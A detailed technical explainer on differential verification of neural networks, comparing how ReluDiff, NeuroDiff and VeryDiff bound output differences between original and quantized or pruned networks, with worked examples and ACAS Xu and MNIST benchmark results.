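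ReluDiff's lead over ReluVal and DeepPoly is much larger when many inputs vary. When only three of the 784 pixels could change, ReluVal and DeepPoly also proved almost all the problems. When every pixel could change by up to 3 grey levels, they proved fewer than half of the problems on the smallest MNIST network and none on the larger two. The pattern was the same on HAR, where all 561 inputs vary.

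On the 300-neuron MNIST network with every pixel varying, ReluDiff took 29 seconds for all 100 problems and ReluVal took 95,458, about 3,200 times as long. But ReluVal's total includes 30 minutes for each of the 53 problems it failed to prove, or 95,400 seconds. The 47 it did prove took only about 58 seconds, a little over a second each, against an average of 0.3 seconds for ReluDiff. So ReluDiff was perhaps four times faster on the problems both could solve, and most of the ratio comes from those ReluVal could not solve in time. The ratio is still a fair lower limit on ReluDiff's overall speedup over ReluVal, because ReluVal would have needed at least 30 minutes for each unsolved problem. This argument does not apply to DeepPoly, which is incomplete and might never have solved them.

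On the 4,096-neuron network with three free pixels, all three tools proved nearly every problem. ReluDiff averaged 3 seconds per problem and DeepPoly 490 seconds. ReluVal averaged about 890 seconds on the 97 problems it proved. ReluDiff's speedup of two orders of magnitude here doesn't depend on how one counts timeouts.

On ACAS Xu, ReluDiff's speedup over ReluVal varied greatly across input regions. For one region, ReluDiff finished all 42 networks in 47 seconds, while ReluVal needed more than six hours and left 8 undetermined. On the hardest group of 45 problems, ReluDiff was only 1.7 times faster in total and failed to prove 17.

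ReluDiff did worst on the largest MNIST network with every pixel varying, where it proved only 22 of 100 problems in a total of 141,605 seconds. If the 78 failures each used the full 30 minutes, the 22 proofs averaged about 55 seconds. So ReluDiff seems to have proved these problems quickly or not at all, with splitting input ranges doing little for the rest. Having 784 varying inputs would help explain this, since halving the range of one pixel leaves the other 783 unchanged. Paulsen and colleagues say that they designed the method for control applications, which have few inputs, and that whether dividing input ranges works well elsewhere remains an open problem.

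Even on this network, the first pass gave bounds nearly 100 times more accurate than ReluVal's and about 10 times more accurate than DeepPoly's. The comparison with DeepPoly is more informative because DeepPoly approximates each ReLU with slanted lines, while ReluDiff uses constants, which are cruder. ReluDiff was still more accurate because it applied its approximation to differences. Paulsen and colleagues took this as a sign that a differential method with better approximations would be even more accurate.

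### What the constants throw away

In five of the nine cases, ReluDiff stores a numeric interval for z, which can lose information even when it is as tight as possible. In the two-input example, z for the unstable neuron ranges over exactly [0, 1.1], so no narrower interval would be sound. But the interval doesn't show which inputs make z large and which make it zero, information that the analysis of later layers could have used.

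Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds the two first-layer outputs, with weights of 1 in both networks. The other output's difference is −0.1x₁, so ReluDiff computes

−0.1x₁ + [0, 1.1], which lies in [−0.6, 0.7].

The true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The upper end follows from information already available to ReluDiff. Since d is always positive here, z is at most d = 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. Adding −0.1x₁ leaves at most 0.1x₂, which never exceeds 0.5. ReluDiff gets a looser bound because it replaces d with its maximum, 1.1, before the addition, so the x₁ terms cannot cancel.

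The loss is worse when one difference reaches the output by two paths. Suppose two neurons in the next layer both take in z with weight 1 in each network, both stay on, and the output subtracts one from the other. The contributions of z cancel on every input, so their true total is 0. Because ReluDiff keeps only constant bounds, it computes [0, 1.1] − [0, 1.1] = [−1.1, 1.1]. The same failure makes ordinary interval arithmetic poor at comparing two networks. ReluDiff avoids it between the networks, but not between different paths through them.

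The error is small when a layer has only two neurons, but in the largest MNIST network a neuron sums as many as 1,024 incoming differences. Once these differences are constants, the bound has to allow for all of them reaching their worst values on the same input, even if no such input exists. The next layer multiplies the excess by its weights and adds it up again. In *NeuroDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and colleagues call the result a "severe error-explosion" and attribute it to eager concretization, their term for how ReluDiff discards the symbolic information in d as soon as either neuron of a pair is unstable.

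How much this matters depends on the region and the networks. In a small region, most neurons are always on or always off, so most differences stay symbolic. In a larger region, more neurons are unstable and fewer expressions survive to the later layers. When the networks are close, d is small and the errors start small, because the constants are no larger than the differences they replace. The errors can still accumulate in a deep or wide network until the bound exceeds ε. NeuroDiff, the successor tool, keeps part of the dependence on the input by using sloped bounds instead of constants.

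## NeuroDiff: linear bounds and added symbols

NeuroDiff, which Paulsen and Wang published later in 2020, keeps ReluDiff's treatment of the weighted sums but bounds z, the difference after the ReLU, with sloped lines instead of constants. For some unstable neurons, it also adds a symbol that stands for z, so that it can cancel in later layers.

### Sloped lines

The lines come from the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If d is the difference before the ReLU, then

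min(0, d) ≤ z ≤ max(0, d).

Suppose d ranges over [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the bounds on z become 0 ≤ z ≤ d, and if u is at most 0, they become d ≤ z ≤ 0. In both cases the bounds are linear in d, and NeuroDiff keeps the symbolic expression for d where ReluDiff would use a number.

If l is negative and u is positive, max(0, d) and min(0, d) both bend at zero. NeuroDiff replaces each with the straight line between its two endpoints:

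- upper line: u(d − l)/(u − l), which rises from 0 at d = l to u at d = u
- lower line: −l(d − u)/(u − l), which rises from l at d = l to 0 at d = u.

To show that the lines are sound, subtract. The upper line has to be at least 0 and at least d, and the lower line at most 0 and at most d:

- upper line − 0 = u(d − l)/(u − l)
- upper line − d = −l(u − d)/(u − l)
- 0 − lower line = −l(u − d)/(u − l)
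- d − lower line = u(d − l)/(u − l).

Since u and −l are positive and d lies between l and u, none of these four expressions is negative. The upper line is therefore never below max(0, d), the lower line is never above min(0, d), and z lies between them. The proof doesn't depend on the signs of the two neurons' inputs, so the lines are valid whether the neurons are on, off or unstable.

The gap between the lines is −l at the left end and u at the right end, so it averages (u − l)/2. ReluDiff's constants are usually l and u, which makes the gap between them u − l, twice as large. For a single neuron, concretizing the lines immediately would give ReluDiff's interval again, because the upper line's maximum is still u and the lower line's minimum is still l. The lines help in later layers, where the expressions can combine and partly cancel before the tool concretizes them.

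After the first unstable neurons, d has a symbolic upper bound and a symbolic lower bound instead of one exact expression. NeuroDiff applies the upper line to the upper bound and the lower line to the lower bound, using each bound's own minimum and maximum as l and u. An upper bound that never falls below 0 passes through the ReLU unchanged, even if d can be positive or negative.

### One neuron worked through

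Paulsen and Wang demonstrate the method on the small network for which ReluDiff computed [−3.11, 2.56]. Both inputs lie in [−2, 2], and each of the two hidden layers has two neurons:

| Neuron | Weights in f | Weights in f' |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, first neuron | 1.9, −1.9 | 2, −2 |
| First layer, second neuron | 1.1, 1.0 | 1, 1 |
| Second layer, first neuron | 2.1, −1.0 | 2, −1 |
| Second layer, second neuron | 0.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |
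| Output | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

For the first neuron of the first layer, the difference before the ReLU is d = 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, which ranges over [−0.4, 0.4]. With l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, both lines have slope 1/2, and the bounds are

0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 0.2 ≤ z ≤ 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.2.

(The paper's derivation of the upper bound misprints both coefficients as 0.5.) For any given input, the bounds are 0.4 apart, compared with 0.8 for ReluDiff's constant bounds of −0.4 and 0.4.

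Single-network verifiers also use sloped lines, but they use them to bound the neuron's value. Neurify would bound this neuron's output between 0.95x₁ − 0.95x₂ and 0.95x₁ − 0.95x₂ + 3.8 in f, and between x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ + 4 in f'. Subtracting these bounds puts z between 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ − 3.8 and 0.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 4. These lines have the same slopes as NeuroDiff's. The band between them is 7.8 thick, almost 20 times as thick as NeuroDiff's, because Neurify's error grows with the neuron's value, while NeuroDiff's grows only with the difference.

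NeuroDiff's lower line is still looser than necessary here. The two neurons' inputs, 1.9(x₁ − x₂) and 2(x₁ − x₂), always have the same sign, so both neurons switch on together and z is exactly max(0, d). This means z is never negative, but the lower line falls to −0.4 at x₁ = −2, x₂ = 2. The lines depend only on d, so they do not reflect that d and the neuron's input rise and fall together.

### When one neuron is known to be on

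If one neuron of the pair is on throughout the region, NeuroDiff can use the identities from ReluDiff, z = max(−n, d) when the original neuron is on and z = min(n', d) when the modified neuron is on. Here n and n' are the two neurons' inputs. Each identity gives one bound without any approximation and can tighten the other:

| Neuron that is on | Lower bound on z | Upper bound on z |
|---|---|---|
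| Original | d | (d − l)(u + lo(n))/(u − l) − lo(n) |
| Modified | (d − u)(lo(n') − l)/(u − l) + lo(n') | d |

The formula in the first row is the line from −lo(n) at d = l to u at d = u, and it applies if −lo(n) lies between l and u. The formula in the second row is the line from l at d = l to lo(n') at d = u, and it applies if lo(n') lies between l and u.

For example, let the original neuron's input range over [0.05, 3] and d over [−0.1, 0.1]. The general lines are d/2 − 0.05 and d/2 + 0.05, which are 0.1 apart. The special formulas give a lower bound of d and an upper bound of 0.75d + 0.025. These bounds are 0.05 apart at d = −0.1 and meet at d = 0.1, so the average gap is 0.025, which is a quarter of the general gap and an eighth of the gap between ReluDiff's constants.

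### A symbol for a hidden difference

Sloped bounds still lose precision when one difference reaches the output by several paths, as ReluDiff's constant bounds do. In the example network, both second-layer neurons receive z from the first neuron, with weights 2 and 1 in f', and the output subtracts one from the other. If both neurons passed their inputs on unchanged, the output difference would contain 2z − z = z, but the tool would use the upper expression for 2z and the lower one for −z. It would then count the error of 0.2 three times, adding 0.6 to the bound instead of 0.2.

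NeuroDiff avoids this by introducing a symbol, s, that stands for z. It stores the bounds on s separately and passes s to the next layer as if it were another input to the network. Terms in s then cancel just as terms in x₁ and x₂ do, so 2s − s becomes s. NeuroDiff substitutes the stored bounds only when it concretizes, using the upper or lower bound depending on the sign of the remaining coefficient of s.

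In the example, s cancels only partly, because the tool treats the second layer's neurons as unstable and bounds them with sloped lines that scale s by different factors. The upper bound on the output difference contains 1.19s from one neuron and 0.73s from the other, which leaves 0.46s. The lower bound contains 1.92s and 0.86s, which leaves 1.06s.

The symbol also introduces some error of its own. Without it, the upper expression for the first second-layer neuron's difference lies in [0.38, 0.62], so it passes through the ReLU unchanged. With s in the expression, the range becomes [−0.42, 0.62], because s can vary over its whole band. The expression can now be negative, so NeuroDiff has to apply a sloped line. The cancellation is worth more than this extra error, but not by a wide margin. The upper end of the output interval falls from 1.42 to 1.18:

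| Method | Interval for f' − f | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bounding with Neurify | [−21.83, 21.12] | 43 |
| ReluDiff | [−3.11, 2.56] | 5.7 |
| Sloped bounds | [−1.97, 1.42] | 3.4 |
| Sloped bounds and one symbol | [−1.65, 1.18] | 2.8 |
| True range | [−1.07, 0.62] | 1.7 |

Part of the remaining slack is avoidable. The second neuron of the second layer adds two ReLU outputs with positive weights, so its input is never negative. But Neurify's linear lower bounds go below zero, which makes the neuron look unstable. Treating it as always on would narrow the last computed interval to about [−1.57, 1.06].

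### What symbols cost

Paulsen and Wang found that giving every unstable neuron a symbol can reduce the benefit, because one symbol may then depend on another. Suppose NeuroDiff adds a second symbol, t, for the first neuron of the second layer. The bounds on t would contain s, so concretizing an expression in t would require substituting the bounds on t and then the bounds on s. With many layers, these substitutions would form long chains, which NeuroDiff would have to repeat each time it splits the input region.

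NeuroDiff therefore replaces s with its bounds before storing the bounds on t, so that the bounds on t depend only on x₁ and x₂. This limits the compute needed for concretization, but it removes s from that neuron's difference. At the output, one neuron contributes t and the other still contributes a multiple of s. These terms can no longer cancel, although both partly describe the same quantity, so adding t removes the benefit of adding s.

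Adding symbols also increases computation time. NeuroDiff stores each bound as a list of coefficients, one for each input and each symbol, so every symbol makes the matrix products larger. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so a few dozen symbols would make up most of each list. On MNIST, with 784 inputs, the same number would add little to each list's length.

NeuroDiff limits the number of symbols and gives them to the earliest unstable neurons, whose errors have the most layers left in which to grow. The limit is

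N = N₁ + N₂/2 + N₃/3 + …,

where Nₖ is the number of unstable neurons in layer k. With 20 unstable neurons in each of four layers, N is about 42. That is enough for every unstable neuron in the first two layers and two in the third. The rule is a heuristic, and Paulsen and Wang justify it by their experience that symbols for the earliest neurons greatly improve both running time and accuracy. VeryDiff, which proved more problems than NeuroDiff on both ACAS Xu and MNIST when Teuber and colleagues compared them, keeps a symbol for each approximation error instead.

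### Results on ACAS Xu

Some of NeuroDiff's gain over ReluDiff comes from Neurify's tighter ranges for individual neurons. To separate this gain from the effect of their own two changes, Paulsen and Wang compared NeuroDiff with ReluDiff+, a version of ReluDiff they built that also uses Neurify's ranges. They describe ReluDiff+ as slightly but consistently better than ReluDiff.

The modified networks were again the 16-bit copies. Each problem had a 30-minute limit and up to 12 threads. The code checks the difference in only one output score.

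| ACAS Xu | Proved by NeuroDiff | Proved by ReluDiff+ | NeuroDiff's total time | ReluDiff+'s total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 143 of 143 | 141 of 143 | 2,075 s | 7,500 s |
| ε = 0.01 | 138 of 143 | 91 of 143 | 16,657 s | 96,553 s |

These totals sum the paper's results for individual input regions, and they show NeuroDiff leading by 47 proofs at ε = 0.01. The paper's text reports a lead of 53 out of 142 problems, which does not match its table.

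At ε = 0.05, ReluDiff+ failed on only two problems, so there was little room for improvement. The gap between the tools was much larger at the stricter tolerance. On the largest group, in which all 45 networks share one input region, NeuroDiff proved 41 problems and ReluDiff+ proved 15.

The largest speedups at ε = 0.01 are over 5,000-fold, but they come from single problems that NeuroDiff solved in 0.3 seconds and ReluDiff+ did not solve. The two groups of 42 networks are more informative. On one, NeuroDiff took 3.8 seconds and ReluDiff+ took 9,115, a ratio of about 2,400. Five timeouts account for 9,000 of those seconds, so ReluDiff+ spent about 115 seconds on the 37 problems it proved, and NeuroDiff was at least 30 times faster on those. The same calculation gives a factor of at least 73 for the other group.

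NeuroDiff was slightly slower than ReluDiff+ on a few easy problems. On one, NeuroDiff took 1.6 seconds and ReluDiff+ took 1.1. Paulsen and Wang attribute this to the overhead of the symbols. They report that on every benchmark where NeuroDiff was slower, the difference was a matter of seconds.

### Results on the largest MNIST network

For MNIST, Paulsen and Wang focused on the network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, because both tools handled the smaller ones easily. They let 15 to 27 randomly chosen pixels take any value, whereas the ReluDiff experiments had varied only three. They tested 100 problems for each number of pixels, all with ε = 1.

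| Free pixels | Proved by NeuroDiff | Proved by ReluDiff+ | NeuroDiff's total time | ReluDiff+'s total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 237 s | 1,610 s | 6.8 |
| 18 | 100 | 88 | 541 s | 34,506 s | 63.8 |
| 21 | 100 | 30 | 1,004 s | 145,065 s | 144.5 |
| 24 | 99 | 1 | 7,860 s | 179,716 s | 22.9 |
| 27 | 83 | 0 | 49,824 s | 180,000 s | 3.6 |

The speedup rises and then falls because of the time limit. With 100 problems of at most 30 minutes each, no tool can take more than 180,000 seconds. ReluDiff+ reaches that maximum at 27 pixels, while NeuroDiff's time keeps growing. Only the first row has no timeouts, and in that row NeuroDiff is about 7 times faster. At 21 pixels, ReluDiff+ averaged about 635 seconds on the 30 problems it proved, while NeuroDiff averaged 10 seconds over all 100.

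The other MNIST test let every pixel vary by up to p grey levels, with p from 3 to 8. ReluDiff+ began to struggle at p = 4, while NeuroDiff handled values up to 6. Paulsen and Wang point out that the region for p = 6 has about 10¹³⁸ times the volume of the region for p = 4. The ratio is this large because the region has 784 dimensions, and each side is only 1.5 times as long. The width of the computed bounds is a more useful measure for comparing the tools.

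### Why the two changes help each other

Paulsen and Wang also ran the tool with each change alone. The table shows the average tolerance that a single forward pass could prove on the same network, before any splitting. Smaller tolerances are better. The factors in brackets show the improvement over ReluDiff+.

| p | ReluDiff+ | Sloped bounds only | Symbols only | NeuroDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
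| 3 | 0.59 | 0.42 (1.39) | 0.43 (1.38) | 0.20 (2.93) |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.70 (1.46) | 0.87 (1.18) | 0.36 (2.85) |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.06 (1.52) | 1.47 (1.09) | 0.56 (2.87) |
| 6 | 2.29 | 1.47 (1.55) | 2.19 (1.04) | 0.79 (2.90) |
| 7 | 3.02 | 1.92 (1.58) | 2.96 (1.02) | 1.04 (2.91) |
| 8 | 3.80 | 2.39 (1.59) | 3.77 (1.01) | 1.30 (2.93) |

These averages explain where each tool began to fail. With ε = 1, a problem needs no splitting if the first bound is below 1. The average rises above 1 at p = 4 for ReluDiff+ and at p = 7 for NeuroDiff. Splitting evidently did little to help with the harder problems here either.

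Timeouts don't affect this comparison, so it is the cleanest measure of the method itself. The average gain is about 2.9 times at every p, well below the paper's headline figure of "up to five times".

At p = 8, adding symbols alone tightens the bound by only 1%, but adding them to the sloped bounds cuts it from 2.39 to 1.30. If the two changes worked independently, together they would tighten the bound by a factor of about 1.6, but the actual factor is 2.93.

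A symbol is useful only if it stays in the expression until another copy of it can cancel it. ReluDiff+ concretizes whenever a pair contains an unstable neuron, which removes every symbol from the expression. In the two-input example, if ReluDiff+ introduced s after the first layer, it would replace s with numbers at the second layer, and the output interval would remain [−3.11, 2.56]. With sloped bounds, s passes through the second layer with a smaller coefficient and can still cancel at the output.

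This also explains why symbols alone do fairly well at p = 3, where more neurons are stable and pass symbols on intact. Paulsen and Wang confirmed in the MNIST runs that symbols worked best when much of the network was stable.

Sloped bounds in turn depend on symbols. They preserve part of the expression for d, which helps little if most of d's range comes from constants added by earlier layers. In the same inspection, sloped bounds helped most when the differences had wide ranges and still contained a lot of symbolic information. A new symbol adds such information by combining a neuron's accumulated error into a single term that later sloped bounds can carry forward.

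## VeryDiff: differential zonotopes

NeuroDiff has to limit how many symbols it keeps because each one has its own bounds, which may contain other symbols. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024 and revised in 2025, avoids this problem by storing its bounds as zonotopes. A zonotope gives every approximation error its own variable, and all of these variables range over [−1, 1]. Since no variable's range depends on another variable, VeryDiff can keep them all.

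### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of vectors of the form

c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₘeₘ, with every eᵢ in [−1, 1].

The vector c is the centre. Each variable eᵢ moves the point along its vector gᵢ, called a generator. For a layer of a neural network, the vectors have one entry per neuron, so every neuron gets a linear expression in the same variables.

An input box is a simple zonotope with one variable per input. In the small network of Athavale and colleagues, both inputs lie in [0, 1], so x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. The two hidden neurons receive

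x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂.

Weighted sums introduce no error. A layer with weights W and biases b turns the centre c into Wc + b and each generator gᵢ into Wgᵢ, and the result is again a zonotope.

A neuron's range is also easy to find. The variables are independent, so each can take whichever sign makes the expression largest or smallest. The range is therefore the neuron's centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For the two neurons above, this gives 1 ± 1 = [0, 2] and 0 ± 1 = [−1, 1].

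The second neuron is unstable, and a zonotope cannot represent its ReLU exactly. If a neuron's input n ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive, the standard rule replaces max(0, n) by

λn + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −lu/(2(u − l)).

The new variable e records where the true output lies in a band between two parallel lines. For n in [−1, 1], λ is 1/2 and μ is 1/4, so the neuron's output becomes 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25 + 0.25e₃. (Athavale and colleagues print 0.5 for the last two terms, which is sound but makes the band twice as thick as necessary.)

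The network's output is the sum of the two neurons, 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies in [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2], and adding the neurons' separate intervals would give [0, 3].

A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it can include values that a ReLU never outputs. The expression for the second neuron's output ranges over [−0.5, 1], although a ReLU's output is never negative. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) removes the impossible values by constraining the output to be at least 0 and at least n. Finding a range then requires solving a linear program instead of adding up weights. VeryDiff uses plain zonotopes. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, which builds on VeryDiff, can instead take the neurons' ranges from stronger single-network verifiers.

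### Three zonotopes with shared variables

VeryDiff propagates one zonotope for f, one for f' and one for the difference. The first two start as copies of the input box, with the same variables, and the difference starts at 0. As the analysis proceeds, each zonotope may contain these variables:

| Source of the variable | In f | In f' | In the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | yes | yes | yes |
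| ReLU errors in f | yes | no | yes |
| ReLU errors in f' | no | yes | yes |
| Errors in the difference's own ReLU step | no | no | yes |

Teuber and colleagues prove that, for every input, some choice of the variables simultaneously gives the values of f and f' and their difference. The three zonotopes therefore describe the same pair of computations, and a variable means the same thing wherever it occurs.

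Let D be the zonotope for the difference between a layer's incoming values, and H' the zonotope for the incoming values in f'. The difference after the weighted sums is

WD + (W' − W)H' + (b' − b).

This is ReluDiff's identity, in the form that applies the old weights to the inherited difference. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff also add an inherited and a fresh difference, but VeryDiff adds them variable by variable, including the variables for ReLU errors. If a variable raises one term and lowers the other, its effects partly cancel. This step is exact, so VeryDiff approximates only at the ReLUs.

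For example, suppose a neuron is off in f and unstable in f'. The difference after its ReLU is then h', the modified neuron's output. If the next layer's weight changes from w to w', the rule gives wh' + (w' − w)h' = w'h', which is the correct contribution. The terms combine correctly because both copies of h' contain the same error variable. If VeryDiff used a separate variable for the error in each copy, it would treat the errors as independent, and the result could be too wide.

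### The ReLU rule

VeryDiff distinguishes the same nine cases as ReluDiff. As before, n and n' are the paired neurons' inputs, d = n' − n, and z is the difference between their outputs.

| Original neuron | Modified neuron | z | New variable in the difference zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | no |
| off | on | n' | no |
| on | off | −n | no |
| on | on | d | no |
| off | unstable | max(0, n') | no |
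| unstable | off | −max(0, n) | no |
| on | unstable | d + max(0, −n') | yes |
| unstable | on | d − max(0, −n) | yes |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and d | yes |

The first four cases are linear. When one neuron is off and the other unstable, VeryDiff copies the unstable neuron's output, including the error variable, from the zonotope of that neuron's network. ReluDiff would replace this output with constants. A pruned neuron counts as off in f', so it never requires a new variable in the difference.

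If the original neuron is on and the modified one unstable, then

z = max(0, n') − n = (n' − n) + (max(0, n') − n') = d + max(0, −n').

VeryDiff keeps d unchanged and applies the standard ReLU rule to −n', which adds a variable. The error is small if n' only just crosses zero. In the earlier example, with n in [0.05, 3], n' in [−0.05, 3.1] and d in [−0.1, 0.1], VeryDiff's band is 0.049 thick, compared with 0.2 for ReluDiff's constants and an average of 0.025 for NeuroDiff's special formulas. The same method works when the networks' roles are exchanged.

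Neither of these cases needs the new variable. Since max(0, −n') = max(0, n') − n', f' already has a variable for the same error. Reusing it would keep the zonotope smaller and allow more cancellation in later layers.

### The band for two unstable neurons

When both neurons are unstable, VeryDiff relies on the fact that a ReLU never enlarges a difference:

min(0, d) ≤ z ≤ max(0, d).

Let d range over [l, u], with l negative and u positive. A zonotope stores one expression for z and one new error variable, so the upper and lower bounds have to be parallel lines. For the upper bound, VeryDiff uses the same line as NeuroDiff, which has slope λ = u/(u − l) and equals

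λd − lu/(u − l).

The lower bound has the same slope and must stay below min(0, d). The upper line lies −l above min(0, d) at d = l, and u above it at d = u. At d = 0, where min(0, d) bends, the distance is −lu/(u − l), which is smaller than both. Between these points the distance changes linearly, so lowering the line by max(−l, u) is exactly enough:

λd − lu/(u − l) − max(−l, u) ≤ z ≤ λd − lu/(u − l).

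VeryDiff stores the line halfway between the two bounds and gives the new variable a weight of max(−l, u)/2.

NeuroDiff gives its lower line a different slope, −l/(u − l). For d in [−0.1, 0.3], the bounds are:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroDiff | 0.25d − 0.075 | 0.75d + 0.075 | from 0.1 at d = −0.1 to 0.3 at d = 0.3 |
| VeryDiff's formula | 0.75d − 0.225 | 0.75d + 0.075 | 0.3 throughout |

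The gap between NeuroDiff's lines averages (u − l)/2. VeryDiff's band is thicker than this unless −l = u, in which case the two methods give the same lines. No parallel band can be thinner than max(−l, u), whatever its slope.

The thicker band can also widen the range. In this example, VeryDiff's expression ranges over [−0.3, 0.3], although z cannot fall below −0.1. The result depends on the order of subtraction. Teuber and colleagues subtract the modified network from the original. Applying their formula in that order and then reversing the signs gives a slope of 0.25 and a range of exactly [−0.1, 0.3], though the band is still 0.3 thick. A tool could choose the flatter of the two slopes for each neuron and never widen the range at this step.

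VeryDiff uses a thicker band so that it can represent z with a single expression. If z reaches the output as 2z − z, VeryDiff counts the error once, whereas NeuroDiff without a symbol counts it three times.

### One neuron with two slightly different weights

The one-input example with f(x) = max(0, 2.1x) and f'(x) = max(0, 2x) shows what the difference zonotope adds. With x in [−1, 1], x is e₁. The two ReLUs have inputs 2.1e₁ and 2e₁, so both are unstable, and the difference between their inputs is d = −0.1e₁.

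The standard ReLU rule gives each network an error variable of its own:

- f: 1.05e₁ + 0.525 + 0.525e₂
- f': e₁ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

−0.05e₁ − 0.025 − 0.525e₂ + 0.5e₃,

which lies in [−1.1, 1.05]. The e₁ terms have nearly cancelled because the networks share the input variable. The errors have not, because e₂ and e₃ are different variables, and they account for over 95% of the width.

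The difference zonotope starts from d instead. Since d lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the slope is 1/2, the band is 0.1 thick, and

z = −0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄.

This lies in [−0.1, 0.1], which is almost 11 times narrower. The true range is [−0.1, 0].

Now suppose the next layer multiplies the neuron's output by 1 in f and by 1.1 in f'. The linear rule adds 0.1 times f' 's output to z:

(−0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄) + 0.1(e₁ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃) = 0.05 + 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₃ + 0.05e₄.

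The e₁ terms partly cancel, and the result lies in [−0.1, 0.2]. Adding the intervals [−0.1, 0.1] and 0.1 · [0, 2] would give [−0.1, 0.3], and subtracting the two networks' zonotopes would give [−1.1, 1.15]. The true range is [0, 0.1].

Zonotopes sometimes give looser bounds than intervals. If the weight falls to 0.9 in f' instead, nothing cancels, and the difference zonotope gives [−0.3, 0.2] while interval arithmetic gives [−0.3, 0.1]. The zonotope's bound is looser because its expression for max(0, 2x) can be as low as −1.

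### NeuroDiff's example with VeryDiff's rules

Applying VeryDiff's rules by hand to NeuroDiff's small two-input example gives [−1.95, 1.75] for the output difference:

| Method | Width of the interval for f' − f |
|---|---|
| Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes | 28.4 |
| ReluDiff | 5.7 |
| VeryDiff | 3.7 |
| NeuroDiff, with one symbol | 2.8 |
| True range | 1.7 |

VeryDiff does worse than NeuroDiff here, mainly because of the last hidden layer. The two error variables that VeryDiff adds there contribute 2.2 of the total width of 3.7. Each reaches the output by only one path, so they cannot cancel, and the thicker bands widen the bound without any benefit.

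Keeping all the variables should matter more in larger networks, where an early error can reach the output along many paths. But it also makes the zonotopes larger. If all 300 hidden neurons in each of two ACAS Xu networks were unstable, the difference zonotope would have 905 variables: 5 for the inputs and 300 for each of the three kinds of error. NeuroDiff's cap would allow about 122 symbols in that case. VeryDiff saves some work by dropping the variables for inputs that cannot change, so an MNIST problem with 15 free pixels starts with 15 variables instead of 784.

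To prove ε-equivalence, VeryDiff checks whether the difference zonotope's range lies within ε of zero for every output. If it doesn't, VeryDiff splits the input region and tries again, as ReluDiff and NeuroDiff do.

### What the difference zonotope contributes

Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope. The version without it propagated only the zonotopes for f and f' and subtracted them, and the rest of the program was unchanged. Each problem had a two-minute limit on a single thread.

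The modified networks came from VeriPrune, an earlier project on equivalence verification that pruned networks by removing whole neurons with small weights. For ACAS Xu, it removed 5 to 30% of the neurons, and ε was 0.05. For MNIST, Teuber and colleagues used the smallest of the three standard networks with 5% of its neurons removed, and ε was 1. They let either every pixel vary by 3 to 6 grey levels or 15 to 24 pixels take any value. They left out problems in which the centre of the input region already violated ε-equivalence.

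| Benchmark | Problems | Proved with the difference zonotope | Proved without it | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 306 | 150 | 149 | 0.8 |
| MNIST | 701 | 352 | 23 | 0.9 |

On MNIST, the difference zonotope raised the number of proofs 15-fold. Without it, VeryDiff could prove nothing in the larger regions. The networks in this test differ more than the 16-bit copies in the earlier benchmarks, because removing a neuron changes its output by its entire value.

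On ACAS Xu, it made almost no difference to the number of proofs. There was little room for improvement, because the simpler version had already settled 301 of the 306 problems, 149 with a proof and 152 with a counterexample. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so splitting works well and crude bounds were often enough. Splitting helps much less on MNIST, where the quality of the first bound matters more.

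A median speedup below 1 means that the difference zonotope slowed VeryDiff down on the typical problem. The median of 0.8 on ACAS Xu corresponds to about 25% more time. The medians cover only problems that both versions solved, which were easy enough for the simpler method. On MNIST, they leave out the proofs that only the difference zonotope made possible, at least 329 of 352. Some of the shared problems still ran much faster with the difference zonotope, by a factor of up to 33.6 on ACAS Xu and about 3,000 on MNIST.

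### VeryDiff against NeuroDiff

NeuroDiff's code checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class, and chooses its splits to suit that check. Teuber and colleagues saw no clear way to adapt those splits to checking all outputs, so they had VeryDiff check NeuroDiff's narrower property instead. They used pruned networks from the same source, this time including all three MNIST networks.

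| Benchmark | Problems | Proofs: VeryDiff | Proofs: NeuroDiff | Counterexamples: VeryDiff | Counterexamples: NeuroDiff | VeryDiff's median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 338 | 169 | 121 | 161 | 79 | 43.1 |
| MNIST | 1,089 | 457 | 410 | 242 | 48 | 4.5 |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff found counterexamples to 161 of the 338 problems, so at most 177 are provable. VeryDiff proved at least 95% of the provable problems, while NeuroDiff may have missed almost a third. On MNIST, VeryDiff proved only 11% more problems than NeuroDiff and left 390 undecided.

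The two-minute time limit probably hurt NeuroDiff more. Its own experiments had allowed 30 minutes and up to 12 threads per problem, and a tool that is typically 43 times slower will time out more often under a shorter limit. The speedups cover only problems that both tools solved, so timeouts do not inflate them.

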